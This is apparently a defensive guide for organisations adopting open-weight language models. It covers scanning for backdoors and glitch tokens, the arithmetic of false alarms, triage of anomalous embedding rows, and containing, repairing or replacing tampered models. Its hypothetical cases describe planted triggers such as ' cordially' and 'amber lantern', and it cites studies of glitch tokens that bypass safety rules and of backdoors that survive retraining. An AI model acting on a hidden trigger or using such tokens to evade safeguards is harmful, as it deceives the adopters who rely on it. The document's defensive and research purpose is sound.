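| 20.6% | 8.8 | 2,058 | 0.4% |

Even a false-positive rate of 1% would make about 92% of the alarms false, because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by 999 to 1.

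The last row uses the upper limit given earlier for the false-alarm rate of Microsoft's scanner, which raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. At that rate, only one alarm in 235 would be real, though the scanner's true false-alarm rate may be far lower.

The false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. To establish that with 95% confidence, a scanner's makers would need to test around 3,400 clean models without a false alarm. Bulut's test, the largest of its kind in the previous section, used 320 clean models.

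The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how common backdoored weights are. Malspark's scan doesn't measure this because it looked for malicious templates and surplus data. The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). If backdoored weights were as rare in those repositories as the five malicious files, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 2,260 false alarms and four real ones.

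#### What to block automatically

If a statistical scanner flags a model, the pipeline should put the model on hold but not reject it automatically, and the adopter should not treat the flag as grounds for accusing the provider. The pipeline can automatically reject a model for a hash mismatch, missing weights or surplus data, because these checks have definite answers and, if the cause turns out to be innocent, the adopter has usually lost only the time needed to download the model again.

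Most adopters can hold every flagged model for review, even if nearly all the alarms are false. An organisation that takes in 50 models a year would have one false alarm every two years at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about ten a year at 21%. A hosting site with millions of models could not review the alarms by hand at either rate.

A second test can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose it detects 90% of backdoored models, wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Applied to the 109 alarms in the 1% row, it would leave about eight real alarms and five false ones, so 61% would be real. But the two tests together would miss two of the ten backdoored models, compared with about one for the first test alone. The benefit would be smaller if both tests tended to flag the same harmless oddities.

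Each added test that can put a model on hold increases the share of clean models held up. With five independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 2%, about 9.6% of clean models would be held up. The adopter should decide before scanning which tests can trigger a hold and which are used only to investigate one.

A pass is also limited evidence that a model is clean. With a 1% false-positive rate, it lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. This assumes the attacker used a kind of backdoor the scanner can detect.

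#### Human review

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start approving everything. The adopter can counter this by occasionally sending a model with a known, harmless backdoor through the pipeline without telling reviewers which one it is. This tests both the scanner and the reviewers. The adopter can also run the scanner on models it has good reason to trust, to measure the false-positive rate for the kinds of model it uses.

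The reviewer should receive the scanner's raw output, the comparison with the parent model and the provider's explanation. The reviewer should also have a deadline, because a team that waits weeks for an answer may download the model privately and skip the pipeline. If the deadline passes without a decision, the model should stay on hold and the case should go to someone more senior.

### Signing, registration and loading

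Once a model has passed the first five gates, the adopter lists the hash of every file and signs the list with its own key. The key should not be on the machines that test models, where a malicious file could steal it. Someone other than the person who requested the model should approve it.

The files then go into an internal registry, and production servers load models only from there. After this point, nothing that happens to the public repository can affect the running model. But the adopter also stops receiving fixes automatically, so someone has to watch for new versions and run them through the same checks.

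At gate 7, the server recalculates the hashes before it loads the model and does not start if any file differs from the signed list or is missing from it. Hashing the 62.6 GB Gemma 4 download takes about a minute if the server can read 1 GB per second. The list should also cover the software that runs the model.

### When to scan again

Approval applies only to the exact files and the use that the adopter tested. Most changes require some of the gates again, but not all of them:

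| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Gates 4 to 6, with the approved version as the reference; include prompts unlike the training data |
| Merging | All gates for any parent not yet approved, then gates 3 to 6 for the result |
| Quantisation | Gates 2 to 6, with allowance for rounding; ordinary performance tests on the quantised version |
| Vocabulary change | Gates 3 to 6, with a comparison of behaviour before and after |
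| Template change | Gates 2, 3 and 6 |
| New scanner, or a major update to one | Gate 5 for registered models, starting with those that can do most harm |
| Newly published hashes or signs of an attack | A search of the registry and of every machine that stores models |
| New tools or permissions for the model | Gate 5, with tests for the new kinds of harm |

Fine-tuning needs a fresh scan even if the adopter did it in-house, because the training data may introduce a backdoor.

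An adopter that keeps a separate hash of the weights in a GGUF file can avoid rescanning them after a template change. If the hash still matches, the adopter needs to review only the template and other metadata.

A new scanner will also produce new false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about two models in a registry of 200 clean ones. The adopter should not withdraw a working model because of a single alarm, but could limit the model's permissions while someone investigates.

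### What to log

Logs should let an investigator establish which model produced an output, what went into it, and what happened next.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Intake | Web address, exact commit, date, hash of every file, and the provider's signature and documents |
| Gates 2 to 6 | Tool versions and settings, raw scores, each decision, who made it and why |
| Loading | Hashes of the model, template and any adapter; software version; server and time |
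| Each request | Time, model hash, token numbers in and out, and settings for randomness |
| Each action by an agent | The full command, its result, the permissions used and any network connection |

Token IDs are worth logging as well as text. If someone has tampered with the tokenizer, the text may look normal while the IDs show what the model actually received or produced. At four bytes per ID, 100,000 requests a day of 2,000 tokens each add only 0.8 GB to the daily log.

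These logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so the adopter should restrict access and set a deletion date. That date should leave time to investigate problems discovered late, since a backdoor may stay dormant for months. For a low-risk model, the adopter might keep full records for only a sample of requests. The hashes and scan results contain no personal data, so the adopter can keep them while the model is in use and for some years afterwards.

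According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced warning signals during the July intrusion, but nothing connected them while the attack was under way. The agents had also compressed and scrambled their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they reproduced the scrambling. An adopter should therefore keep the original data as well as the alerts, in storage that the model and its tools cannot change.

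Investigators may also need an AI model to read the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety measures blocked requests that contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. That model should pass the same checks as any other.

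### Matching the effort to the model's job

Every model needs gates 1 and 2. The fake Qwen2 repositories attacked the computer during loading, so the model's intended use made no difference. The later gates matter more as the model can take more actions.

| Use | Gates 3 to 5 | Gates 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser whose output a person reads | Automatic tokenizer, template and embedding checks; backdoor tests optional | Signed copy, hash check at load, occasional review of outputs |
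| Customer chatbot with no tools | The same, plus one general backdoor scanner | Request logs, and alerts for repeated or unusual outputs |
| Classifier that influences payments or other decisions | Comparison with a reference model, plus backdoor tests built around the decision | Human review of a random sample, and a limit on the value it can approve alone |
| Agent that can run commands or spend money | Every available test, run with the agent's real tools in an isolated copy of its environment | A monitor that checks each command, minimal permissions, and human approval for irreversible actions |

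Limiting what the model can do is often more effective than adding another scan. The timdedid template needed an agent with permission to run commands, while Mir2k's needed a person to paste a command into PowerShell. The first attack would have failed against an offline summariser without command-line access, even with no scanner, but users would still have needed a warning about the second.

The same reasoning applies to backdoors that no scanner detects. If the invoice model can only recommend payments below £500 and a person checks a sample every week, the trigger "amber lantern" can still cause losses, but they are limited. If the model can pay any invoice by itself, one missed backdoor could empty the account. If an adopter cannot afford the full set of tests for an agent, it should give the agent fewer permissions until it can.

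## Deciding whether an anomalous embedding is a security incident

When a routine rescan finds an outlying embedding row in a model that is already serving customers, someone has to decide whether to file a bug report or call the security team. Most such rows are accidents, and treating one as an attack can take a working service offline. But missing a real attack leaves a backdoor in the running model.

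### Events and incidents

The US standards agency NIST publishes the most widely used definitions of "event" and "incident". *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an event that either jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates a law or security policy. An imminent threat of either also counts as an incident.

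Finding an outlying row is therefore an event. It becomes an incident if somebody changed the row without permission, because such a change compromises the system's integrity even before it does any damage. Nelson and colleagues' examples of incidents include an attacker compromising a vendor's software before customers receive it, which resembles poisoning a model upstream. A provider who plants a backdoor has no authority over the adopter's system, though it might argue that it had every right to change its own weights.

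An under-trained token that nobody planted does not meet this definition, but an outsider who uses one to bypass a safeguard may cause an incident.

Definitions written for AI depend on harm instead of authority. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, favours the OECD's definition, which covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to certain kinds of harm. If a glitch token made a pharmacy chatbot give the wrong dose and a patient took it, that would be an AI incident even though there was no attacker. An adopter can use both definitions, since such a case needs an urgent response but not necessarily a search for an intruder.

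### Seven triage questions

The questions below are a recommendation, because neither NIST's guidance nor OWASP's explains how to assess a row of an embedding table.

#### 1. Do the files match the signed release?

The adopter recalculates the hashes of the files on the server and compares them with the list it signed when it approved the model. It then compares that list with the provider's.

- If the server's files differ from the adopter's list, something changed them in-house, and the adopter should treat this as an incident until it finds out what.
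- If only the provider's list differs, the change happened before approval, on the way from the provider.
- If everything matches, the row was already there when the provider signed the files.

OWASP lists a hash mismatch as a possible sign of both an attack on the model and an ordinary break-in, so the adopter should investigate the server as well as the weights. The adopter should also read the embedding's row from the running model's memory, because malicious code can alter embeddings after loading.

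#### 2. Is the anomaly in the original developer's version?

If the developer's own release contains the same row, the anomaly is almost certainly an accident of training. The other possibility is that someone planted it at the developer, which would affect every user of the model.

The token's text can also help distinguish an attack from a training artifact. Land and Bartolo found the code fragment "ForCanBeConverted" among the under-trained tokens of Qwen1.5, StableLM 2 and Llama 3. A string that is under-trained in several models is unlikely to have been planted to attack one adopter.

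A row may also look suspicious because it is better trained than expected. Land and Bartolo found that supposedly unused special tokens had often received some training, probably because code and programming guides mention them by name.

#### 3. Did the row change along the supply chain?

If the anomalous embedding's row differs from the developer's, the adopter compares the versions between the developer's and its own to find out who changed it. The adopter should treat a change to only one row, or any change the provider denied making, as an incident until the provider explains it. If the provider disclosed that it trained the embeddings, only an unusually large change needs an explanation.

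An unchanged embedding row rules out tampering only in that row, because a backdoor can be elsewhere in the weights, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

#### 4. Can outside text produce the token?

If no text can produce the token, people who can only send messages cannot use it, and the case is less urgent. The adopter should test this on the live system, because an input filter may block a control token that the tokenizer would accept. The adopter's own software might still insert the token, and anyone could submit it directly if the service accepts raw token IDs.

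If text can produce the token, someone may enter it by accident. Even the tab character appeared to be untrained in GPT-2, so a user could have entered an untrained token by pasting a few cells from a spreadsheet.

#### 5. Does the model respond with garble or with a consistent, purposeful action?

The adopter should run this test on an isolated machine with fake versions of the model's tools. Wu and colleagues describe typical output from a glitch token as repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated to the prompt. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor trigger instead tends to make the output more predictable.

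Predictability can be a misleading sign of a security incident, however. *GlitchPatch* (Tang et al.) cites a user's report of ChatGPT 6 repeating a token endlessly, which is predictable but of no use to an attacker. It is more helpful to ask whether anyone would gain from the response, as somebody would from a changed payment address but not from an irrelevant answer about curry.

A few trials are not enough, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a token causes a harmful action in 20% of runs, the chance of never seeing that action is about 11% in ten runs (0.8¹⁰) and about 0.1% in thirty. The adopter should also try variants of the token and the words around it, since Microsoft found that a shortened or corrupted trigger can still work.

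If somebody has changed an embedding row, garbled output does not rule out an attack. For example, the backdoors that Nie and colleagues planted in generative models made the answers worse without any obvious benefit to an attacker.

#### 6. Does the token appear in the logs?

The adopter should search by token number, because a text search can return many false matches. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer turns "Infrastructure" into a different, normal token. A text search for "rastructure" would find every mention of infrastructure, even if the glitch token had never occurred.

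Repeated use of the token by one account suggests somebody knows what it does, while scattered appearances in ordinary documents suggest accidents. If the token appears only in the adopter's own tests, nobody else used it during the period the logs cover. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends logging session numbers, which help an investigator trace what the model did after the token appeared.

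#### 7. What tools and data could the model reach?

Whatever the cause, the urgency of the case depends on what the model can affect. The adopter should check the permissions the model actually has, which may be wider than anyone intended, and find out who or what acts on its output. A model without tools can still do damage if another program runs the code it writes.

### Harmful behaviour without proof of intent

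A model can respond consistently and harmfully to particular words even if nobody planned it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. It added 121 combinations of irrelevant details about who the code was for and ran each prompt five times.

Without the added details, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, or 68 of 250 responses, compared with about 48 expected at the normal rate. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer.

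The evidence has some weaknesses. Another language model judged the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person also scored. The Tibet figure also appears to be the largest increase among the 121 combinations, so chance probably accounts for part of it. However, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive terms.

Irrelevant words made the model's code less safe for groups that the Chinese government dislikes, so a triage team could easily take this for a backdoor. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It thinks the model more plausibly learned negative associations with these words when it was trained to follow Chinese content rules, and that these associations affected its code.

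The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classified an earlier report of the experiment as an AI incident because of indirect harm. It would be hard to call this an incident under NIST's definition without evidence of an unauthorised change or a policy violation. An adopter who finds something similar should restrict the model's use straight away, but has no basis for accusing the provider of sabotage.

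### Severity levels

An organisation can use the answers to assign each anomaly one of four levels. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as how critical the system is, how the incident affects operations and data, and how easily the organisation could recover. The levels and response times below apply those ideas to embeddings.

| Level | Evidence | Start work |
|---|---|---|
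| Defect | Row unchanged since the developer's release; no purposeful response or misuse | In the normal repair queue |
| Low | Unexplained change, but the model has no tools, sensitive data or influence on decisions | Within one working day |
| Medium | Unexplained change in a model that can act, influence decisions or read sensitive data; or an outsider misusing an accidental glitch token | The same day |
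| High | A reproducible response that would benefit an attacker, or logs that show serious harm, whatever the cause | Immediately |

If the adopter can't yet answer a question, it should assume the worse plausible answer. Missing logs, for example, are not evidence that nobody used the token.

The person in charge should be able to raise the severity level, because a short table cannot cover every difference in how serious a mistake is. For example, Microsoft points out in its advice on AI incident response that a wrong answer about medicine is more serious than the same kind of mistake in a trivia quiz.

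### Three hypothetical cases

The organisations, tokens and figures below are invented.

| | A: leftover token | B: altered row | C: added token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's job | Customer chatbot | Handling refund requests | Drafting internal reports |
| Files match the signed release? | Yes | Yes, the reposter's | Yes, the fine-tuner's |
| In the developer's version? | Yes | Token yes, altered row no | No |
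| Changed along the chain? | No | Yes, by the reposter | Added by the fine-tuner |
| Can text produce it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response | Garble | Approves the refund | Normal |
| Logs | 3 requests | 41 emails | In 212 of 5,300 drafts, never in a prompt |
| Reach | No tools or private data | Refunds of up to £50 | Reads confidential files |
| First level | Defect | Medium | Medium |
| Final level | Defect | High | Defect |

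**Case A.** A scan finds a very short embedding row for the token "xtFieldCacheRef". The developer's release has the same row, and all three logged requests containing the token came from a customer who had pasted in code. The adopter files a bug report and would reopen the case if someone began using the token to get past the chatbot's safety rules.

**Case B.** The adopter downloaded a fine-tuned model from a reposter who claimed to have copied it exactly. One embedding row, for the token " cordially", differs from the fine-tuner's version. This is enough to declare a medium-level incident before anyone tests the model, because the reposter's claim was false and the model can pay out money.

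The logs contain 41 emails with the word "cordially", and the model approved refunds for 38 of them. People who use the word might have better claims, so the team removes it from the same emails and runs them through an isolated copy of the model. The copy approves only 12, so the word accounts for about 26 refunds, worth at most £1,300, and 24 of those went to the same two bank accounts. This makes the incident high-level and strongly suggests that somebody knew about the trigger and used it.

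**Case C.** A fine-tuned model has one more vocabulary entry than its parent, " orvane", which the fine-tuner never mentioned. The parent has no row for this token to compare against, so the team looks at the model's behaviour. The token appears unprompted in 4% of drafts, as a breaker token might. Since the model reads confidential files, the team treats this as a medium-level incident.

The drafts suggest a more ordinary explanation. In 207 of the 212, the token comes at the end of a section. The fine-tuner then supplies training examples that use it as a section marker, and the team confirms that adding the token to a prompt has no other effect. The team then treats the case as a defect, and the fine-tuner has to correct its documentation.

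### Which anomalies to treat as incidents

One policy is to treat every confirmed anomaly as an incident until someone clears it. Microsoft argues for this kind of caution in general, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm while a late one can do a lot. An attacker could also make a planted row look like an accident.

Escalating anomalies takes little effort only when there are few of them. At an hour each, one person would need about 14 weeks to clear the 556 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. A security team that receives hundreds of harmless cases may also stop reading them carefully.

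The alternative is to handle apparent accidents as defects. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) offers some support with a count from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% did not involve an attacker.

That figure is weak evidence about any particular row. It covers only failures that reached the news, and a successful backdoor may go unnoticed. The period it covers also ended before most organisations began running open-weight language models, and it describes incidents rather than anomalous embeddings. Probably well over 95% of anomalous rows are accidental, since accidents are common and no planted row is known outside research.

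A stronger objection to the second policy is that attackers can exploit accidents. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When the researchers fed the models the same text as ordinary tokens, the figure fell to 6.1%, so the glitch tokens themselves seem to cause most of the problem. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36% in its own tests. It also reports similar risks in moderation systems, so an external filter may not stop the attack.

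On balance, the adopter should treat an anomalous row as a defect if it matches the developer's release and triggers no purposeful response, and as an incident until cleared if somebody changed or added it without explanation. Software can compare all 556 anomalous rows in Llama 3 8B with the developer's version in seconds, so people can concentrate on the few that differ. This policy assumes the developer is trustworthy, so if an agent has access to money or secrets, the adopter should also test how it behaves when given the tokens whose anomalous rows are unchanged.

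The adopter should still address an anomaly it classifies as a defect. If a glitch token bypasses a safety rule, the adopter should fix it as quickly as any other security vulnerability, even without evidence that anyone has exploited it.

Some cases will never have a clear answer. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, and Microsoft notes that an investigation may narrow the possible causes without isolating one. The adopter should therefore set a deadline, perhaps ten working days for a medium-level incident. If nobody has explained the row by then, it is usually better to replace the model and record the cause as unknown than to keep running it during the investigation.

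## Containing the incident and repairing or replacing the model

When a team finds that someone has tampered with a model, it is better to preserve the evidence before replacing the model. Deleting it immediately and installing another is the quickest response and may stop the harm, but it can destroy evidence of what the attacker changed and leave copies of the bad weights running elsewhere.

### The CoSAI framework and its missing playbook

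The *AI Incident Response Framework*, published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in October 2025, describes five phases of response. It lists backdoors among the incidents a team may face, but none of its six sample playbooks covers a backdoor in weights from a third party. The closest one deals with poisoned training data, and its main step is to scan the training dataset, which an adopter of outside weights seldom has. The last column of the table below adds the missing steps.

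| Phase | What CoSAI recommends | What to add for suspect weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List the models in use, assign roles, practise | Keep an approved fallback model from a different source |
| Detection and analysis | Confirm the incident and estimate its scope | Compare all the weights with a reference, and search the logs for the token |
| Containment | Disable tools, isolate systems or go back to an earlier model | Block the token, and find every model derived from the weights |
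| Eradication and recovery | Find the cause, repair the model, test it and restore service in stages | Decide whether to repair or replace, and test for other triggers |
| Post-incident activity | Hold a review within one or two weeks and update the playbooks | Add the bad files' hashes to the intake checks |

OWASP (2025) goes further on the model's files, advising teams to remove suspect weights and their fine-tuned variants from every registry and cache, recheck the hashes of weights, tokenizers and adapters, and then regenerate the AIBOM. The steps below for individual tokens and rows are recommendations.

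### The first actions

CoSAI advises teams to make forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft puts containment before investigation and aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. A team can usually do both at once, because turning off a model's tools does not change its files. If the model may be doing harm, one person should cut its permissions while another starts copying. Otherwise, the team should finish the copy before containing the model.

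| Action | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the evidence | A short delay and some storage | Everything, because the model keeps running |
| Cut tools and permissions | Automated work stops or passes to staff | People and other software that act on the model's text |
| Block the token on input | Some legitimate requests fail or lose a word | Variants of the trigger, other triggers, and any route without the filter |
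| Mask the token on output | Occasional awkward wording | Triggers that arrive in the input |
| Return to an earlier approved version | Loss of later fixes and improvements | Data the bad model has already written, and the same flaw if the earlier version shares it |

#### Copying the evidence

The team should copy the weights, tokenizer, chat template, configuration, adapters, logs and the software that runs the model. For an agent, Matsuoka also recommends recording its startup prompts, tool descriptions, stored memories and document indexes, since an attacker could have hidden instructions in any of them. The team should hash every copy, note who made it and when, and store it where the model's credentials don't work. It should also suspend automatic log deletion.

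Copying the weights usually takes a few minutes. Copying the logs may take longer, so the team should start with those due to be deleted soonest. The saved logs should include the model's original outputs, because the model may answer differently when an investigator repeats the prompt. If the team suspects that code altered an embedding after loading, it should save the server's memory before restarting the server, since the altered embedding may exist nowhere else.

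CoSAI also warns that attackers can target the AI tools investigators use. Nobody should analyse the logs with a model that shares the suspect weights, because the logs may contain the trigger.

#### Cutting permissions

Matsuoka recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outbound connections, stopping automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody knows the trigger, so they should come before any attempt to filter it.

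In CoSAI's sample division of roles, an incident commander authorizes an engineer to take the model offline and also consults the legal team. Adopters should agree in advance that the person on call can cut permissions immediately, without waiting for that consultation.

#### Blocking the token

An input filter can reject a request that contains the token, delete the token, or replace it with other tokens that spell the same text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests deletion on six small backdoored models. For each model, Khilar deleted the one token that the detector had named, which was only part of the trigger. The backdoors' average success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%, but in one model the backdoor still worked 23% of the time.

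Deleting a word can change the meaning of a request, so it is safer to send important requests to a person. The filter should check token IDs after tokenization and also search the text for variants. The strings "cordially", "Cordially" and " cordially" (with a leading space) may be three different tokens, and an attacker may have planted a response to more than one.

To mask a token on output, the software sets its score to minus infinity before the scores become probabilities. If the token t had probability p(t), every other token v now has the probability:

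p′(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(t))

For example, if t had a probability of 30%, masking it raises a token with 35% to 50%. The model can usually still write the masked word using smaller tokens.

Masking directly suppresses breaker tokens, which a model produces unprompted. It also closes a gap in an input filter that checks only the user's message. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one without passing through that filter.

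Microsoft considers block lists necessary in an emergency but "a losing proposition" as a permanent solution, because attackers adapt. Another reason to treat them as temporary with a tampered model is that someone who planted one trigger may have planted a second.

#### Returning to an earlier version

An earlier approved version is the fastest replacement, but the team should first check its embedding row for the suspect token, since both versions may have the altered row if they came from the same reposter. If there is no clean version, the work should go to staff or to a different model.

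Changing the weights does not remove what the bad model has already written. An agent may have saved harmful instructions in its memory or in a shared document, and the replacement could read and follow them. Matsuoka therefore recommends rebuilding memories and indexes from records of known origin instead of restoring the old databases whole.

### Finding past uses and other copies

During triage, the team searched the logs by token number to avoid false matches. It now needs to search by text as well, because older logs may contain only text, and other models in the organisation may use vocabularies that give the same text different token numbers. Both searches should go back to the day the model entered service.

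The team should also trace the damage back to the requests that caused it. For example, if several suspicious refunds went to one bank account, the team should read every request that led to a payment to that account, including any without the token. Those requests may reveal another trigger.

A hash search will find exact copies of the weights, but quantised, merged or fine-tuned versions have different hashes. The adopter's registry should list these, though people may have made others without recording them. A comparison of the suspect row can help. If e_clean is the row in the reference model, e_bad the altered row and e_copy the row in a possible derivative, the share of the alteration that the derivative inherited is:

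share = ((e_copy − e_clean) · (e_bad − e_clean)) / ‖e_bad − e_clean‖²

A share near 1 means the derivative has the altered row, and a share near 0 means it does not. Suppose an attacker changed "sat" in the toy table from (−0.3, 0.7, 0.5) to (0.7, −0.3, 0.5). A quantised copy with the row (0.7, −0.2, 0.5) has a share of 0.95. An equal mixture of the clean and altered models has the row (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) and a share of 0.5.

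This comparison covers only the row. A model trained on the suspect model's answers could have learned the same behaviour and still have a normal row, so the team should also trace where those answers went. They should clear saved responses too, or a product may keep serving them after the model is removed. Matsuoka points out that offline copies can stay in service after a provider withdraws a model, and this also applies to copies on laptops and test machines inside the adopter's organisation.

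### Repair or replacement

The right repair depends on whether the anomaly is an accident or the result of tampering.

| Repair | Accidental glitch token | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tokenise around the token | Good first choice | Temporary measure, with no published test |
| Restore the row from a reference | No use if the reference has the same row | Enough only if nothing else changed |
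| Fine-tune | May help if the new data contains the token | Weak evidence of removal |
| Prune | No clear reason to expect improvement | Weak evidence of removal |
| Replace the model | Seldom worth the cost | Best default |

#### Re-tokenising around a glitch token

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the model and tokenizer unchanged. For each known glitch token, it looks for a sequence of normal tokens that spells exactly the same text. It tests up to eight promising sequences in full prompts and accepts the best one only if it also passes a separate set of prompts. When a request contains the glitch token, GlitchPatch substitutes the accepted sequence before the request reaches the model.

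A simpler approach is to delete the tokenizer rule that creates the glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of normal ones, so the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. For example, the tokenizer builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stops it from producing "Infrastructure".

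Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed, average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small set of trained weights | 70.7% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.4% |
| GlitchProber | Activations while the model runs | 24.6% |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens, because it changes the input only where a listed glitch token occurs. Preparing it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre GPUs, and it slowed the model by less than 0.1% on average.

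The 85.1% figure comes from repeating, spelling and counting characters, the same kinds of task that GlitchPatch uses to choose its substitutions. On more practical tasks, such as answering questions and completing code, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the models still failed about a third of the time. GlitchPatch cannot repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B because no sequence of normal tokens spells them. The adopter must also rebuild the list of substitutions whenever the weights or tokenizer change.

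Tang and colleagues tested glitch tokens, not backdoors. If a backdoor depended entirely on one altered row, re-tokenising the word into smaller pieces should disable it, because the model would no longer fetch that row. But the smaller pieces might still trigger the backdoor if the attacker had also trained other weights to recognise the word.

#### Restoring the row

Restoring an altered row is safe if a complete comparison with the reference weights shows that nothing else changed. The repaired weights are then identical to the reference, so it is simpler to deploy the reference itself, with the developer's signature intact.

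If a fine-tuner also changed other weights for legitimate reasons, the team cannot easily tell whether one of those changes supports the backdoor. In the BERT experiments described earlier, resetting suspicious rows helped only against backdoors planted through embeddings.

Restoring much more than a row may not be enough either. Khilar's backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every scanned weight was reset. The early layers supported the behaviour in several overlapping ways, and removing it from three models required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. Resetting that many layers would also discard much of what the model had legitimately learned from fine-tuning.

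Khilar got better results with a more selective edit, which changed the early layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token. This cut the average success rate across 17 models from 100% to 14%. In the six models where Khilar also tried deleting the token from prompts, deletion worked slightly better, with a success rate of 5% against 10% for the edit. The edit's main advantage is that it is copied along with the weights, whereas each copy needs its own prompt filter.

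#### Fine-tuning and pruning

Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place, as it did in BERT, because the data doesn't contain the trigger. Khilar's backdoors still worked 99% of the time after one pass through clean data. This training didn't change accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a standard test would have missed the backdoors.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known early evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining. As Matsuoka recounts, models that had learned to write insecure code in response to a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. Those models are now old, but the breaker tokens that survived fine-tuning in 2026 show that retraining can still fail.

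Newer removal methods are more promising. Matsuoka cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to resist it. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Matsuoka concludes that such methods can reduce risk under defined conditions but cannot certify that a backdoor is gone.

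Pruning looks less promising, since it did little against the Llama-3-70B and BERT backdoors described earlier.

#### Replacing the model

Replacing the model is the best default after tampering because the adopter does not have to prove that a repair removed every part of an unknown backdoor. The new files should come from a source upstream of the change, such as the fine-tuner if a reposter altered the model. If the fine-tuner is the suspect, the adopter can go back to the original developer's model and repeat the fine-tuning with data it has checked. Replacement may take days and require new prompts and adapters.

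Full replacement is excessive for most accidental glitch tokens. Another model will have its own, and the adopter would have to find them again.

### Tests for returning to service

A clean scan of the weights is not enough to approve a repair, because a backdoor can survive the removal of every change that the scan detects. The decision should depend mainly on behaviour:

| Test | Suggested pass mark |
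|---|---|
| Files | Every hash matches a newly signed list, and no bad copy remains in use |
| Known trigger | No harmful effect in 300 pairs of requests |
| Variants | The same result with different spacing, capitals and parts of the phrase |
| Other triggers | No unexplained alarm from the backdoor tests in the deployment pipeline |
| Ordinary work | Accuracy within five percentage points of the normal level |
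| Surroundings | New credentials, clean memories and caches, and a working monitor |

The accuracy threshold comes from Khilar, who accepted a repair if it also kept perplexity within 5% and the backdoor's success rate below 10%. Perplexity is comparable only between models with the same tokenizer. The 10% limit is too lenient for a model that can pay out money, because the attacker could send more requests.

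To test the known trigger, the team should run each request twice, once with the trigger and once with a harmless word in its place. Without the second run, the team might mistake ordinary approvals for effects of the backdoor. If the trigger changes none of 300 decisions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of decisions it changes is about 1%. With the 96 prompts that Khilar used, the limit would be about 3%. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test.

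If the model passes, the team should restore its permissions in stages. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of the repair, because one successful test proves little about a model whose answers vary. Each period should last long enough for the trigger word to occur naturally several times. If the word is rare, the team can send test messages that contain it.

### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

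This timeline continues Case B, in which a reposter's file had an altered row for " cordially" and the model could issue refunds of up to £50. All details are invented.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A routine scan finds that the row differs from the fine-tuner's version | The engineer on call declares a medium-level incident |
| 0:10 | One engineer turns off the refund tool while another starts copying the evidence | 360 requests a day go to staff, at five minutes each, or 30 hours of work |
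| 0:40 | The team hashes the copies and suspends log deletion | The evidence is safe |
| 1:00 | The team sends every email with the word to staff | The model can still draft replies to the rest |
| 2:00 | The team searches the logs by number and text | 41 emails contain the token; six more contain "Cordially", and the model approved two of those |
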